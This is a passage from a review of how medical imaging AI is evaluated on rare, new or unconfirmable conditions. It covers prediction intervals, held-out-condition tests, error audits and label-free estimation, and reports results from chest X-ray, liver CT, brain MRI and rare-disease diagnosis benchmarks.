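In 2020 the American College of Radiology and RSNA asked the FDA to hold off on autonomous AI in radiology. They sent their letter after an FDA workshop that February, and they counted software that only identifies normal examinations as autonomous (Ridley, *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*). The societies argued that such software had to be as safe as the physicians it replaced, which included using context and noticing secondary findings, and they thought this was "a long way off". They wanted tests at many sites with varied patients and equipment, and they asked the FDA to wait until supervised AI was in wider use (Oakes, 2020, *Radiologists to FDA*).

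The one autonomous use the letter supported was software that looks for undiagnosed chronic disease, such as emphysema or osteoporosis, on scans taken for another reason. This software adds findings to scans that a radiologist still reads, so diseases it doesn't cover are no more likely to be missed than before.

By 2024 the two societies had moved from asking for a delay to setting conditions. With their counterparts in Canada, Europe, and Australia and New Zealand, they endorsed *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024). The statement calls for strict performance standards for autonomous AI, continuous monitoring and a simple way to switch the software off. It also suggests checking whether each image resembles the training data, or comparing the answers of several models, because monitoring finds errors only after they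 have affected patients. Comparing models would help with an uncovered condition only if one of them could recognise it. Models trained on similar data may share the same gap and agree on "normal".

Radiologists were still divided at RSNA's annual meeting in December 2025. Klenske's report in the meeting's daily bulletin describes a debate between Warren Gefter and Saurabh Jha, both of the University of Pennsylvania. Gefter called fully autonomous reading of all chest X-rays "a pipe dream for the foreseeable future", partly because current models aren't comprehensive enough. Jha replied that doctors now use chest X-rays mostly to manage known disease and to check procedures, such as the placement of a feeding tube. He also argued that having a radiologist check every image defeats the purpose of AI.

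Much of Gefter's argument doesn't apply to software that clears only some normal X-rays and refers the rest. Jha's argument is strongest when the doctor has a narrow question, but an X-ray taken to check a tube can also show a tumour nobody was looking for.

Some hospital managers want to go further. In April 2026 the head of NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States, told a conference that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulations allowed it, according to Semafor's *Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (2026). The referral design leaves less room for replacing radiologists than the remark implies. In every hospital study in the table above, radiologists would still have had to read the harder X-rays, which made up more than half of the total.

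## How to estimate performance on a condition without any cases of it

Extrapolation requires an estimate of how well a model performs on conditions it wasn't tested on. Referral does too, because a hospital that lets software clear normal scans has to know how many patients with uncovered diseases the software will also clear. Without cases to test on, evaluators have to use other evidence, such as results from other diseases, images that imitate the missing disease, or the model's confidence. Each method relies on an assumption that evaluators can't fully check with the available data.

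### Pretending that a known condition is missing

In a held-out-condition test, developers choose a disease they do have cases of, keep all of those cases out of training, and then test the model on them. Repeating this with other diseases shows how much performance on unseen diseases varies.

In *Diagnosis by Composition*, Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on 15,609 liver CT scans from one institution. The scans covered six common diseases, including liver cancer, cysts and haemangioma (a benign growth of blood vessels). For each disease in turn, they removed every scan that showed it, even those that also showed something else, and trained a separate model on the rest. The AUCs on the missing diseases ranged from 0.80 to 0.93.

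Removing every scan that shows a condition is stricter than removing only the condition's labels. The CXR-LT competition withheld only the labels for its six unseen findings, according to *Overview of the CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026). If some training images showed a goitre, a model could therefore have learned to treat goitres as normal. Foundation models are a bigger problem because developers who start from someone else's model may not know which diseases were in its training data.

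The choice of what to hold out also affects the result. When Hou and colleagues removed cancer of the bile ducts, two other kinds of liver cancer stayed in the training data. A disease with no similar disease in the training data might be harder for a model, and developers could test this by holding out all the cancers together. The scores measure a training method rather than a finished product, because each comes from a different model and a company would release one trained on all the diseases.

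### From the tested conditions to a new one

Suppose developers have measured a model's sensitivity on 20 conditions, and it averages 90%. For a patient with a 21st condition, the average matters less than how far sensitivity for a single condition can fall below it. A prediction interval gives a range that should contain the sensitivity for the new condition.

Sensitivity can't go above 100%, so statisticians first convert each figure s to log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), a scale without limits. On this scale, 90% becomes 2.20. If m is the average of the converted figures, d their standard deviation and k the number of conditions, the interval is

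m ± t × d × √(1 + 1/k)

The multiplier t depends on k and is 2.09 for 20 conditions at 95% confidence. If m is 2.20 and d is 0.8, and we ignore for now the error in each measured sensitivity, the interval is 2.20 ± 1.72, or 0.48 to 3.91. This converts back to a sensitivity of about 62% to 98%.

A developer could truthfully report an average sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 93%. But that narrower interval describes the average across conditions, and the AI could still miss 38% of cases of an untested 21st condition. Testing more conditions would hardly narrow the interval for an untested one, because it makes the estimate of the average more precise without making the conditions more alike. With 200 conditions and the same spread, the interval for an untested condition would still run from 65% to 98%.

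The same formula, applied to the six AUCs that Hou and colleagues reported, gives an interval of 0.62 to 0.95 for a seventh liver disease. The interval is this wide even though the six AUCs look close together, partly because t rises to 2.57 with only six diseases.

In practice, the error in each measured sensitivity matters. For a condition with 60 test cases and a sensitivity of 90%, the standard error is about 0.43 on the log-odds scale. With 10 cases it is about 1.05, which is more than the spread between conditions in the example. Some of the measured spread would then be due to chance, so the formula would make the interval too wide. A random-effects model corrects for this by estimating the sampling error and the real differences between conditions separately.

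No such correction exists for the main assumption, that the new condition comes from the same pool as the tested ones. Conditions get into a dataset because they are common, well described and possible to confirm, and any of these could also make them easier to recognise. If the missing conditions were harder by one unit on the log-odds scale, their average sensitivity would be 77% and the interval would run from 37% to 95%, but the results for the 20 tested conditions would be the same. Developers can check whether sensitivity is lower for the rarer tested conditions, but they still have to assume that the trend continues beyond the tested set. The chest X-ray collections showed that rare findings are sometimes easier to recognise than common ones.

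Even if the assumption holds, about one in 40 new conditions would have a sensitivity below 62%, and the interval can't be used to identify which ones.

### Testing the findings instead of the disease

Many rare diseases look like new combinations of familiar findings. A developer with no cases of a disease may have many scans showing each of its findings in patients with other diseases, and can use those scans to measure how well the model detects each finding.

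Hou and colleagues built this idea into their model, which learns to score 40 findings, such as low density or a bright rim, at every point in the scan. Radiologists used published guidelines to define each disease as a set of two to five findings that must all be present. The most common liver cancer has four: low density before contrast dye, brightening as the dye arrives, fading afterwards, and a visible capsule. The disease's score is close to the lowest score among its findings. If the first three findings scored 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 but the capsule scored 0.2, the disease would score about 0.2, even though the average is 0.69. To add a disease, radiologists only have to write down its findings.

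Arithmetic then gives lower and upper limits on sensitivity. Suppose the model detects each of four findings in 95% of the patients who have it. It detects all four in 80% of patients if the misses always fall on different patients, and in 95% if they always fall on the same ones. These limits apply only to patients who have all four findings. If 30% of patients with the disease lack one, sensitivity falls to between 56% and 67%. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions describe typical cases and could fit unusual ones more closely.

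The limits also assume that the model detects a finding equally well whatever disease causes it. This may be wrong, since the pneumothorax model did much worse on patients without a chest drain. Some findings may not occur in any other disease, so there are no cases to test them on. Each of the six liver diseases had at least one such finding, and the model had to rely on the similarity between that finding's name and the names of findings it had learned. Hou and colleagues suggest, for example, that a model trained on "central scar" and on "progressive delayed enhancement" might recognise a scar that brightens late.

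A model may also flag a mass without identifying its cause. Hou and colleagues wrote definitions for two rare diseases absent from their data, liver abscess and hepatoblastoma (a childhood cancer), and tested the model on scans from another institution. The AUCs were 0.89 and 0.83, but the comparison scans had no liver lesions, so a model that could only detect the presence of a lesion could have scored well. In a separate public collection, where the model had to tell four liver diseases apart without having trained on the one in question, the AUC was 0.64. Flagging the mass is enough for software that alerts a radiologist, but software that writes the diagnosis must also identify the disease.

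For a new disease, testers can use findings as soon as doctors have described the first patients. *MedFILIP* (2025) describes a model with no training images labelled as COVID-19. The researchers gave it a written description of hazy, blurred shadows towards the edges of both lungs, and it scored how well each X-ray matched. Other lung infections can look much the same, so a match is stronger evidence of that pattern than of COVID-19.

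*Benchmarking Classification Tasks of Chest X-ray AI* (2025) compared models on public and private collections from several countries, and warns that its results for single findings don't justify reporting whole examinations without a radiologist. A disease missing from the reference data may appear as a finding that isn't on the list, like the hilar mass in the Dutch study.

### Stand-in cases

Testers can also look for substitutes for the missing cases, most obviously in published case reports. Cohen and colleagues built their COVID-19 collection largely from such reports. But doctors tend to publish striking cases, and a model may have been trained on the published images.

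Testers can also edit an ordinary image to imitate the condition. Mirroring a normal chest X-ray puts the heart on the right, which imitates a patient whose organs are all reversed fairly well, but not a patient in whom only the heart is on the wrong side. It also reverses the letter that marks left or right. Simulated images, like synthetic case descriptions, contain only known features. A model could also respond to traces of the editing, so testers should include edited images without the disease.

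*Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025) recommends building tests around problems likely to occur in practice, for example by altering a written case or changing the shape of an organ in a scan. It contrasts this with the usual method in computer science, which searches for any small change that makes a model fail, however unrealistic. Such tests are rare among the more than 50 biomedical foundation models the paper covers. Developers had evaluated 3.9% of the models on synthetic data, and 31.4% had no robustness tests of any kind.

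Hospitals can also pick difficult cases from their own archives. Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues did this in 2022 for *The Challenge Dataset*, at a community hospital group in Ontario that was considering a commercial program to sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. Of the 410 X-rays they collected, the 250 most recent served as a sample of ordinary work. The other 160 were hard cases, most of which the team found by searching reports for words such as "unusual", "congenital" and "bullet".

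The developer had reported a sensitivity of 95.9%. Sensitivity was 75.2% on the 250 ordinary X-rays, 20.7 percentage points lower. Much of the shortfall was therefore unrelated to rare conditions. Sensitivity was 50% on the 20 X-rays with unusual findings, with a 95% confidence interval of 27% to 73%. It was about the same on X-rays with critical findings and on those with only one abnormality.

A radiologist then looked at individual errors. The commercial program and three comparison models, which the team had trained on public data, all missed an obvious case of air in the central part of the chest, which can be a surgical emergency. The three comparison models also labeled an X-ray showing a heart on the right side as normal. Two of them flagged the X-ray of a patient with sickle cell disease as abnormal, one for a shadow in the lung and the other for an enlarged heart, but none of the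 models detected the characteristic bone change. A test that scores only whether an X-ray is classified as normal or abnormal counts both flags as correct.

A set like this is much better for showing that a model fails than that it works, because one missed emergency is enough to change how a hospital uses the software, while one correct answer on a rare disease is compatible with a miss rate of up to 95%. The 50% figure also combines many conditions, and a different search would have produced a different mix. Still, collecting such a set takes little extra work. The team estimated that radiologists flagging cases during normal work could have collected 96% of the set within a year.

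### Auditing the errors

The methods so far require somebody to think of the missing condition first. An error audit instead starts from the model's mistakes and looks for something they have in common. *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) sets out a procedure for hospitals and developers. The auditors write down what the system is for, map the ways it could fail, and rank the failures by the harm they could do. They then test the system by examining its errors, comparing subgroups of patients, and trying to make it fail. The aim is to find the worst mistake the system could make, whereas ordinary tests measure its typical performance.

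The best-known example is still the audit of a hip-fracture model from Adelaide in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022). On 400 hip X-rays, half of them with fractures, the model had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. It made ten errors (2.5%). Planned comparisons by age, sex and type of fracture showed nothing alarming.

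A radiologist then reviewed all ten errors and noticed that diseased bones and joints appeared unusually often. The team went back through the 400 X-rays and found six with such changes, caused by severe deformity of the hip joint or by Paget's disease, which makes bone grow thick and misshapen. The model was wrong on three of them. Nobody had labelled these conditions because the model was meant only to find fractures. A doctor who relied on the overall figures would have had no reason to distrust the model in a patient with Paget's disease.

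Three errors in six cases is weak evidence of the true error rate, which could be anywhere from 12% to 88%. The observed rate of 50% is also probably too high, because the team chose this group after seeing errors in it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues accept that such findings may not be statistically reliable, and say the purpose is to discover possible failures. After such a finding, a hospital would know to collect more X-rays of diseased hips, which it would need to measure the error rate.

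An audit can find only conditions that are in the test set. If one hip X-ray in 1,000 shows a particular bone disease, a random set of 400 has a 33% chance of including at least one case. An audit also can't detect that the AI missed a condition if the reference standard missed it too.

### Estimating accuracy from unlabelled cases

Hospitals have huge numbers of scans without a confirmed diagnosis, and a model gives each one a confidence score. Several methods use these scores to estimate the model's accuracy without anyone labelling the scans.

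*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes one of the simplest methods for estimating accuracy on unlabelled data. Suppose a model is right on 90% of the scans in a labelled test set. The developer finds the confidence level that 90% of those scans exceed, say 0.7. If 82% of the scans at a new hospital score above 0.7, the estimated accuracy there is 82%.

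Accuracy is a poor measure when most patients are healthy, so Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, extended the approach to sensitivity and other measures. Their tool, MOVAL, adjusts the confidence scores separately for each class, because models tend to be overconfident about common classes and underconfident about rare ones. They tested it on three classification tasks, one with skin lesions and two with everyday photographs. For the version that combines several confidence scores, estimates were off by an average of 3.1 percentage points for accuracy but 15.8 for sensitivity. An error that large could mean that a true sensitivity of 80% is estimated as 64% or 96%.

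MOVAL adjusts the scores for a class only if the labelled data include real cases of it, so it cannot adjust them for an uncovered condition. Li and colleagues designed the tool mainly for changes in scanners and imaging methods, and they advise users to check that the new patients have similar patterns of disease to the old ones.

A better algorithm wouldn't make it possible to estimate accuracy on a missing condition from images and confidence scores alone. Two hospitals could have identical X-rays even if every hazy lung at the first is ordinary pneumonia and a third of those at the second are a new infection that looks the same. A model that reports "pneumonia" each time would be right far more often at the first hospital, but its inputs and confidence scores would be the same at both. Any method that uses only those must give both hospitals the same estimate, so it is wrong for at least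 one of them. Garg and colleagues proved more generally that accuracy on new data can be worked out only under assumptions that also determine the correct answers. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that more scans give an increasingly precise description of the images but can't determine which explanation of the labels is true.

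Under *covariate shift*, the mix of images changes, but images that look the same still have the same diagnosis. If the old data also includes images like the new ones, developers can estimate a model's accuracy on the new mix by reweighting its old results. For example, if a model is 95% accurate on images from fixed machines and 80% on images from portable ones, its accuracy at a hospital that uses them equally should be 87.5%. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), most methods make assumptions of this kind. A new disease breaks both assumptions. An image unlike any in the old data has no old result to reweight, and an image of the new disease that looks like ordinary pneumonia has a different diagnosis.

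Under *label shift*, the frequency of each disease changes but its appearance does not. The weight for a disease is its new frequency divided by its old one, which requires dividing by zero if the disease was absent from the old data.

Label-free methods are more useful for choosing between models. *Label-Free Foundational Model Selection for Medical Image Classification under Distribution Shift* (2026) ranked six chest X-ray models for a different hospital without using its labels. At best, the rank correlation with true performance was 0.943, meaning two adjacent models were swapped. A hospital could use this ranking to pick the likely best model, but all six might miss the same rare disease.

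### When no test can confirm the diagnosis

When no test can confirm a condition, a panel of experts can judge whether it is present. In the CXR-LT competition, the organisers took 159 X-rays from another collection, choosing ones that might show one of the six held-out findings, and three radiologists independently reviewed each one.

Voting helps if the experts make different mistakes. If three radiologists each detect 80% of cases, the majority detects about 90% when their errors are independent, but only 80% when all three miss the same subtle cases. Panel members should therefore read cases separately before any discussion and without seeing the model's answer. They should also have later scans and the patient's outcome, if these exist.

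A latent-class model is a statistical alternative in which no test counts as correct. It treats the true diagnosis as unknown and estimates it from how several imperfect tests agree. Suppose every patient has a reading by the software, a reading by a radiologist and a blood test, each positive or negative. Let π be the share of patients with the condition, a₁, a₂ and a₃ the three sensitivities, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ the three specificities. The share of patients who are positive on all three should be

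π a₁a₂a₃ + (1 − π)(1 − b₁)(1 − b₂)(1 − b₃)

Three tests give eight possible patterns of results, each with a similar equation. The patterns' shares must add up to 100%, so only seven of the equations are independent. There are also seven unknowns, so a solution is normally possible. With only two tests, there are three independent equations for five unknowns, and many answers fit equally well.

Multiplying the sensitivities assumes that, among patients with the condition, a miss on one test doesn't make a miss on another more likely. Diagnostic AI often breaks this assumption because developers train it on radiologists' reports. Suppose the software and the radiologist both miss the same third of cases and agree on everyone else. The calculation can then fit the data perfectly by treating their shared answer as the truth. It gives each a sensitivity of 100% and counts as false positives the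 cases that only the blood test found. Three tests give only as many equations as unknowns, so there is no way to detect the problem from the fit. A fourth test gives 15 equations for nine unknowns, which allows some checking, but it has to fail for different reasons.

Both methods need patients, and latent-class models need a lot of them, so neither helps with a disease that has a dozen known cases.

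### Matching the method to the gap

The table rates each method for the four kinds of missing condition.

| Method | Rare | New | Hidden in a broader label | Impossible to confirm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out-condition tests with a prediction interval | Useful if rare conditions are no harder than tested ones | Weak, as the disease may be unlike any tested one | Only once someone has labelled the subtypes | Weak, as conditions that doctors can confirm may be easier |
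| Testing findings | Good if the findings also occur in common diseases | Good once doctors have described the first patients | Useful if the subtypes show different findings | Shows whether the model detects the findings, not the disease |
| Stand-in cases | Good for exposing failures, poor for measuring rates | Possible from the first published images | Useful if someone has thought of the subtype | Poor, as the stand-ins have no certain answer either |
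| Error audit | Only if the test set happens to include a case | None before the disease appears | Best choice | Weak, as auditors can't be sure which answers are errors |
| Label-free estimation | Poor, as it needs labelled cases of the condition | None | Poor, as it gives one figure for the whole label | Poor, as it needs labelled cases of the condition |
| Expert panel | Useful if images exist | Useful once experts have seen enough patients | Good for labelling subtypes | Best choice, if the experts' errors differ |
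| Latent-class model | Poor, as it needs many patients | Poor at first, for the same reason | Possible if several tests can detect the subtype | Good if the tests fail for different reasons |

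## How models have done on conditions they had not seen

Models trained on a broad range of diseases can often detect that something is wrong with a patient who has an unfamiliar disease. They are much worse at naming the disease, and a second disease or unusual anatomy can mislead them. Few experiments have used strictly unseen conditions.

### Detecting that something is wrong

Nabulsi, Sellergren and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for distinguishing normal versus abnormal chest radiographs*, trained a model at Google to sort chest X-rays into normal and abnormal without naming a disease. They used about 250,000 X-rays from hospitals in five Indian cities and removed every known case of tuberculosis. The images dated from 2010 to 2018, so none showed COVID-19. The model's AUC was 0.95 and 0.97 on two sets of patients checked for tuberculosis, but only 0.68 and 0.65 on patients tested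 for COVID-19 at two Chicago hospitals.

The gap has more to do with the other patients in each test than with the diseases. The model's score rises for any abnormality, so it can't tell one disease from another. It can single out patients with one disease only if the other patients have fairly clear X-rays. In the tuberculosis sets, most patients without the disease got low scores. At the two Chicago hospitals, 25% and 32% of the patients without COVID-19 had some other abnormality. Many people with COVID-19 also have a normal chest X-ray, which no model could flag correctly. When the team scored the model on finding any abnormality rather than COVID-19 alone, the AUC was 0.86 at both hospitals, about the same as the 0.87 on ordinary X-rays from India. The model could therefore still pick out abnormal X-rays during an epidemic of a new disease.

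This would limit the model's use for clearing patients. At a threshold chosen for high sensitivity, it classified 59 of 605 patients at the second hospital as normal, and about 44% of those 59 had COVID-19. The share among all 605 patients was 48%, so a "normal" result barely lowered the chance that a patient had the disease. The model may have been right about many of those images, but a doctor could not have relied on a "normal" result to rule out COVID-19.

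COVID-19 was a new disease, but it looks much like other lung infections on an X-ray, and the Indian data probably included many of those. Nabulsi and colleagues write that they tested unseen diseases, not unseen imaging features. A disease with a new appearance would be a harder test. They also relied on written reports to remove tuberculosis cases, so some unrecorded cases may have stayed in the training data.

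A model trained to recognise a fixed list of conditions can help with a disease outside the list by reporting findings it does recognise. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Development and External Validation of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Method*, built a program that recognises 26 chest conditions. Aortic dissection isn't one of them, but the program could report fluid around the lung or a widened space between the lungs, which would prompt a doctor to order more tests. With its help, experienced radiologists' accuracy rose from 81% to 89%, and three less expert groups also improved. This is weak evidence, because the program had an AUC of 1.000 for COVID-19. A perfect score on a disease that often leaves the X-ray normal suggests the program had learned to recognise where the images came from.

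The best-known result on rare cancers in pathology comes from Virchow, a foundation model for tissue slides. *A foundation model for clinical-grade computational pathology and rare cancers detection*, published in 2024, reports an AUC of 0.95 for detecting cancer across nine common and seven rare types. The detector also outperformed specialised single-tissue models on some rare variants, despite having less training data. However, it only had to detect cancer, not identify the type, and the overall AUC could be high even if the detector did poorly on one of the 16 types.

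The rare cancers were probably in Virchow's training data too. The model was trained on about 1.5 million slides from nearly 120,000 patients at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a large cancer centre. The training used no labels, so it may have included many slides of a rare cancer without identifying the disease. Virchow's successor, Virchow2, used more than 3.1 million slides from 225,401 patients at institutions around the world, according to *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis*. A larger collection should help with rare cancers, but it also makes it harder to find one the model has never processed.

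### Naming an unseen finding

In a zero-shot test, a model has to recognise a condition from its name or description, without labelled examples. The 2026 CXR-LT competition included such a test on six chest X-ray findings. Every test image showed at least one of the six, so a model that could only tell normal from abnormal would have done no better than guessing. The winning entry had an average AUC of 0.81 on these findings and 0.93 in a separate test on 30 findings for which it had labelled examples.

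Dong and colleagues ranked the entries by average precision. A model sorts the images by its score for a finding, and average precision measures how many of the images near the top show that finding. A perfect ranking gets 1, and random guessing gets roughly the share of images that show the finding.

| Unseen finding | Test images showing it, of 384 | Guessing | Winning entry |
|---|---|---|---|
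| Scoliosis (sideways curve of the spine) | 273 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| Bulla (large air pocket in the lung) | 36 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| Goitre (enlarged thyroid) | 36 | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Adenopathy (enlarged lymph nodes) | 25 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Osteopenia (thinned bone) | 14 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Infarction (tissue death from lost blood supply) | 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

The winner averaged 0.43, compared with 0.17 for guessing. It did well on bullae and goitres and badly on infarctions, although there were only three infarctions, too few to judge its performance on them reliably. It averaged 0.59 on the 30 familiar findings, but that test had a different mix of images, so the two averages can't be compared directly.

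The winner's performance was also less stable on unseen findings. When the organisers shifted and resized the images slightly and added noise to some, its AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.72 on the unseen findings, but only from 0.93 to 0.90 on the familiar ones. Its yes-or-no answers were much worse than its rankings. At a fixed threshold, it caught an average of 10% of cases with unseen findings and 30% of cases with familiar ones. It would have caught more with a better threshold, but developers normally need cases of a condition to choose one.

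The competition's first zero-shot task, in 2024, had five unseen findings. *CXR-LT 2024* (Lin, Holste and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winner had an average precision of 0.13 and an AUC of 0.74. Most of the rise in average precision to 0.43 two years later doesn't reflect better models. The 2024 test used a random fifth of a large hospital collection, in which the five findings were much rarer, so guessing would also have scored lower. A team from Xiamen University entered similar models both times, and its average precision rose from 0.12 to 0.22 even though its AUC fell from 0.67 to 0.59.

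The models had some earlier exposure to the findings in these competitions. The 2024 winner searched radiology reports for examples of the five findings and trained on those examples. In 2026, all three leading entries used models pretrained on MIMIC-CXR, an American collection of chest X-rays and their reports. Lin and colleagues had taken their labels for scoliosis, osteopenia and bulla from the same reports. A model that learned to match the images with the reports could have learned what these findings look like without anyone labelling them.

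NOVA, a 2025 brain MRI benchmark intended only for testing, has 906 scans of 281 rare conditions from Eurorad, an archive of teaching cases. *Enhancing Brain MRI Anomaly Detection and Reasoning with ROI Rethink* (2026) tested how well models could draw boxes around abnormalities in NOVA and in another set of brain scans that included strokes and tumours. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, located 55% of the abnormalities in the other set but 37% in NOVA. Of the boxes it drew, 32% were wrong in the other set and 57% were wrong in NOVA.

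A weaker model, LLaVA-v1.5-13B, located between 9% and 10% of abnormalities in both sets, so a small gap between common and rare conditions can mean that a model is bad at both. Rarity may not explain the stronger model's whole gap, since teaching cases differ from ordinary scans in other ways. A second comparison set can help separate general weakness at locating abnormalities from weakness on rare ones. *Dynamic Decision Learning* (2026) uses 293 scans of three common types of brain tumour for this purpose.

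*GAZE* (2026) notes that the original NOVA tests gave each model the correct written description of the scan before asking for a diagnosis. The published diagnosis scores therefore show how well a model can diagnose from an expert's description, and a model could score well without being able to interpret the scan.

### When another disease is present

Patients often have more than one condition, so a model that reacts to anything abnormal may name the wrong one. *Beyond Calibration* (Raythatha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested this on CT scans of people with abdominal injuries. The target was bowel injury, which is rare and often fatal if doctors miss it. Only 71 of the 3,147 patients in the training data had this injury.

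The team compared two foundation models with three models trained specifically for the task. It measured sensitivity in 42 patients with a bowel injury and specificity in two groups without one. The first group had 50 patients with no abdominal abnormality, and the second had 58 with an injured liver, spleen or kidney. The team calculated the AUC using the 42 patients with a bowel injury and the 58 with other organ injuries.

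| Model | Training on bowel injury | Specificity, healthy abdomen | Specificity, other organ injured | Sensitivity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP (foundation model) | None | 84% | 33% | 91% | 0.64 |
| RadDINO (foundation model) | Final step only | 100% | 50% | 79% | 0.68 |
| Convolutional network | Full | 96% | 55% | 74% | 0.64 |
| Transformer | Full | 100% | 76% | 43% | 0.58 |
| Winner of an earlier competition | Full | 100% | 88% | 41% | 0.64 |

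MedCLIP, the only model with no training on bowel injury, wrongly flagged bowel injury in two-thirds of the patients who had injured a different organ. Raythatha and colleagues call this organ confusion. A torn liver and a torn bowel can both leave free fluid in the abdomen, and a model that detects the fluid may not identify which organ it came from. MedCLIP would have scored much better if the test had compared patients with bowel injuries to healthy people alone.

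The researchers' figures only partly support their conclusion that training on the task makes models less prone to this error. They base it on the drop in specificity, which was 50 to 51 percentage points in the foundation models and 12 to 41 in the others. But the competition winner kept a high specificity mainly by flagging few patients, and it missed 59% of the bowel injuries. Its AUC was the same as MedCLIP's, so across all thresholds it was no better than MedCLIP at telling a bowel injury from an injury to another organ. None of the five models distinguished these injuries well.

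The test has two other weaknesses. First, the 50 patients with a healthy abdomen came from the training data, which probably raised the scores of the four models trained on it and made their drops in performance look larger. MedCLIP had not been trained on that data. Second, developers had built both foundation models from chest X-rays, so the test gave them an unfamiliar type of scan as well as a rare injury.

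### Unusual anatomy

A body can also be unusual without being diseased. About one person in 500 has a horseshoe kidney, in which the two kidneys are fused. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (2025), Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues built a test called AdversarialAnatomyBench from 200 images, including X-rays, MRI scans and photographs. They matched images of unusual anatomy with ordinary ones and asked 22 models simple questions, such as how many fingers a hand has. Average accuracy was 74% on ordinary anatomy and 29% on unusual anatomy.

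| Model | Ordinary anatomy | Unusual anatomy | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80% | 43% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 40% | 51% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67% | 40% | 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | 25% | 72% |
| MedGemma 4B | 70% | 33% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 44% | 37% | 16% |

The first three rows show the models that did best on unusual anatomy. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest score of the 22 models on ordinary images but one of the lower scores on unusual ones, so a hospital that chose a model by its score on ordinary images would have chosen badly for patients with unusual anatomy.

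Depending on the model, 65% to 95% of errors on unusual images were answers that would have been correct for ordinary anatomy. When the kidneys had fused into one, the models answered "two" 95% of the time. They seem to have defaulted to typical anatomy. A warning that the image might show a rare variant raised accuracy by 5 to 13 percentage points in most of the models tested this way, but lowered it by 6 in one. More reasoning time changed accuracy by at most 4 points. When Mayer and colleagues let leading models answer "Unsure", the models did so for only 2.5% of the unusual images, slightly less often than for the ordinary ones.

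The questions were about counting and position, and the team accepts that it hasn't shown that models diagnose patients with unusual anatomy less accurately. But the questions required no medical knowledge, so a lack of it can't explain the errors.

### Rare diseases in written cases

Models seem to do much better when they also get a written history. *MMRareBench* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 1,756 questions about 403 rare diseases, based on published case reports and nearly 8,000 images from them. On the diagnosis questions, where the researchers had hidden the name of the disease, Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored 76.6 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 75.9. Another language model gave these scores using a scoring guide, so they are not percentages of correct diagnoses, but the guide gave very little credit for a wrong disease.

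The same models did worse when given the diagnosis and asked to plan the treatment. GPT-5 scored highest, at 49.2, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview scored only 29.1. Correctly naming a rare disease is therefore poor evidence that a model will give good advice about it.

A written history can be enough to identify a disease even if the model gets no information from the scan, so the diagnosis scores don't contradict the poor results on images. The scores also don't show how much harder rare diseases are, since the benchmark has no common diseases for comparison. The case reports date from 2005 to 2025, so a model's training data may include some of them, along with the diagnoses that the questions hide.

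The largest gains on obscure diseases come from liteOdyssey, which gives a language model a written diagnostic procedure and access to medical databases and research papers. *Teaching agentic AI to generalize expert diagnostic reasoning in rare diseases* (Nguyen, Gray and colleagues, 2026) describes how clinicians refined the procedure by reviewing its mistakes on 50 cases. The researchers then tested it on 1,243 published cases of 722 diseases, including those 50. GPT-5.4 ranked the correct disease first in 27% of cases on its own and in 59% with liteOdyssey. For the 679 diseases that hadn't appeared in the 50 cases, the figures were 26% and 59%.

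The team also looked separately at 150 cases whose disease it couldn't link to Orphanet's list, which often means the disease is recently described or poorly indexed. GPT-5.4 alone ranked the right disease first in 11% of these cases, and liteOdyssey raised this to 61%. For the other 723 cases from the same collection, the figures work out to about 25% and 59%. The unlinked diseases were therefore much harder for GPT-5.4 alone, but not clearly harder for liteOdyssey. With Claude Opus 4.6 in place of GPT-5.4, liteOdyssey did slightly worse on unlinked diseases (58%) than on linked ones (63%).

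Nguyen and colleagues then added the parts of the system one at a time and scored the 150 unlinked cases more strictly. GPT-5.4 alone got 6% right, and a better prompt did not help (5%). Access to the databases and papers raised the figure to 31%, and the full procedure raised it to 61%. The model knew little about these diseases, so its success depended on finding descriptions of them and weighing those descriptions properly. A system like this can cover a disease that no test set includes, but only after somebody has described the disease.

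Results were much lower on patients from the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, an American programme for people whose doctors have been unable to diagnose them. All 515 patients had eventually received a diagnosis through the network. GPT-5.3 alone ranked the right disease first for 17% of them, and a version of liteOdyssey adapted to such patients did so for 20%. Physicians who reviewed a sample credited the systems with an exact diagnosis more often, in an estimated 27% of cases for GPT-5.3 and 32% for liteOdyssey. These patients were harder to diagnose because ordinary investigations had already failed, but the published cases may also have been too easy.

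### When the patient's own case report gives the answer

Suppose a doctor publishes a report about a child with a rare disorder, and researchers turn the child's symptoms into a test case. Curators of the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO), a catalogue of the symptoms of each disease, read the same report and add the symptoms to the disorder's profile. A diagnostic program that uses HPO will then match the child with a profile based partly on that child, even if the program never trained on the case.

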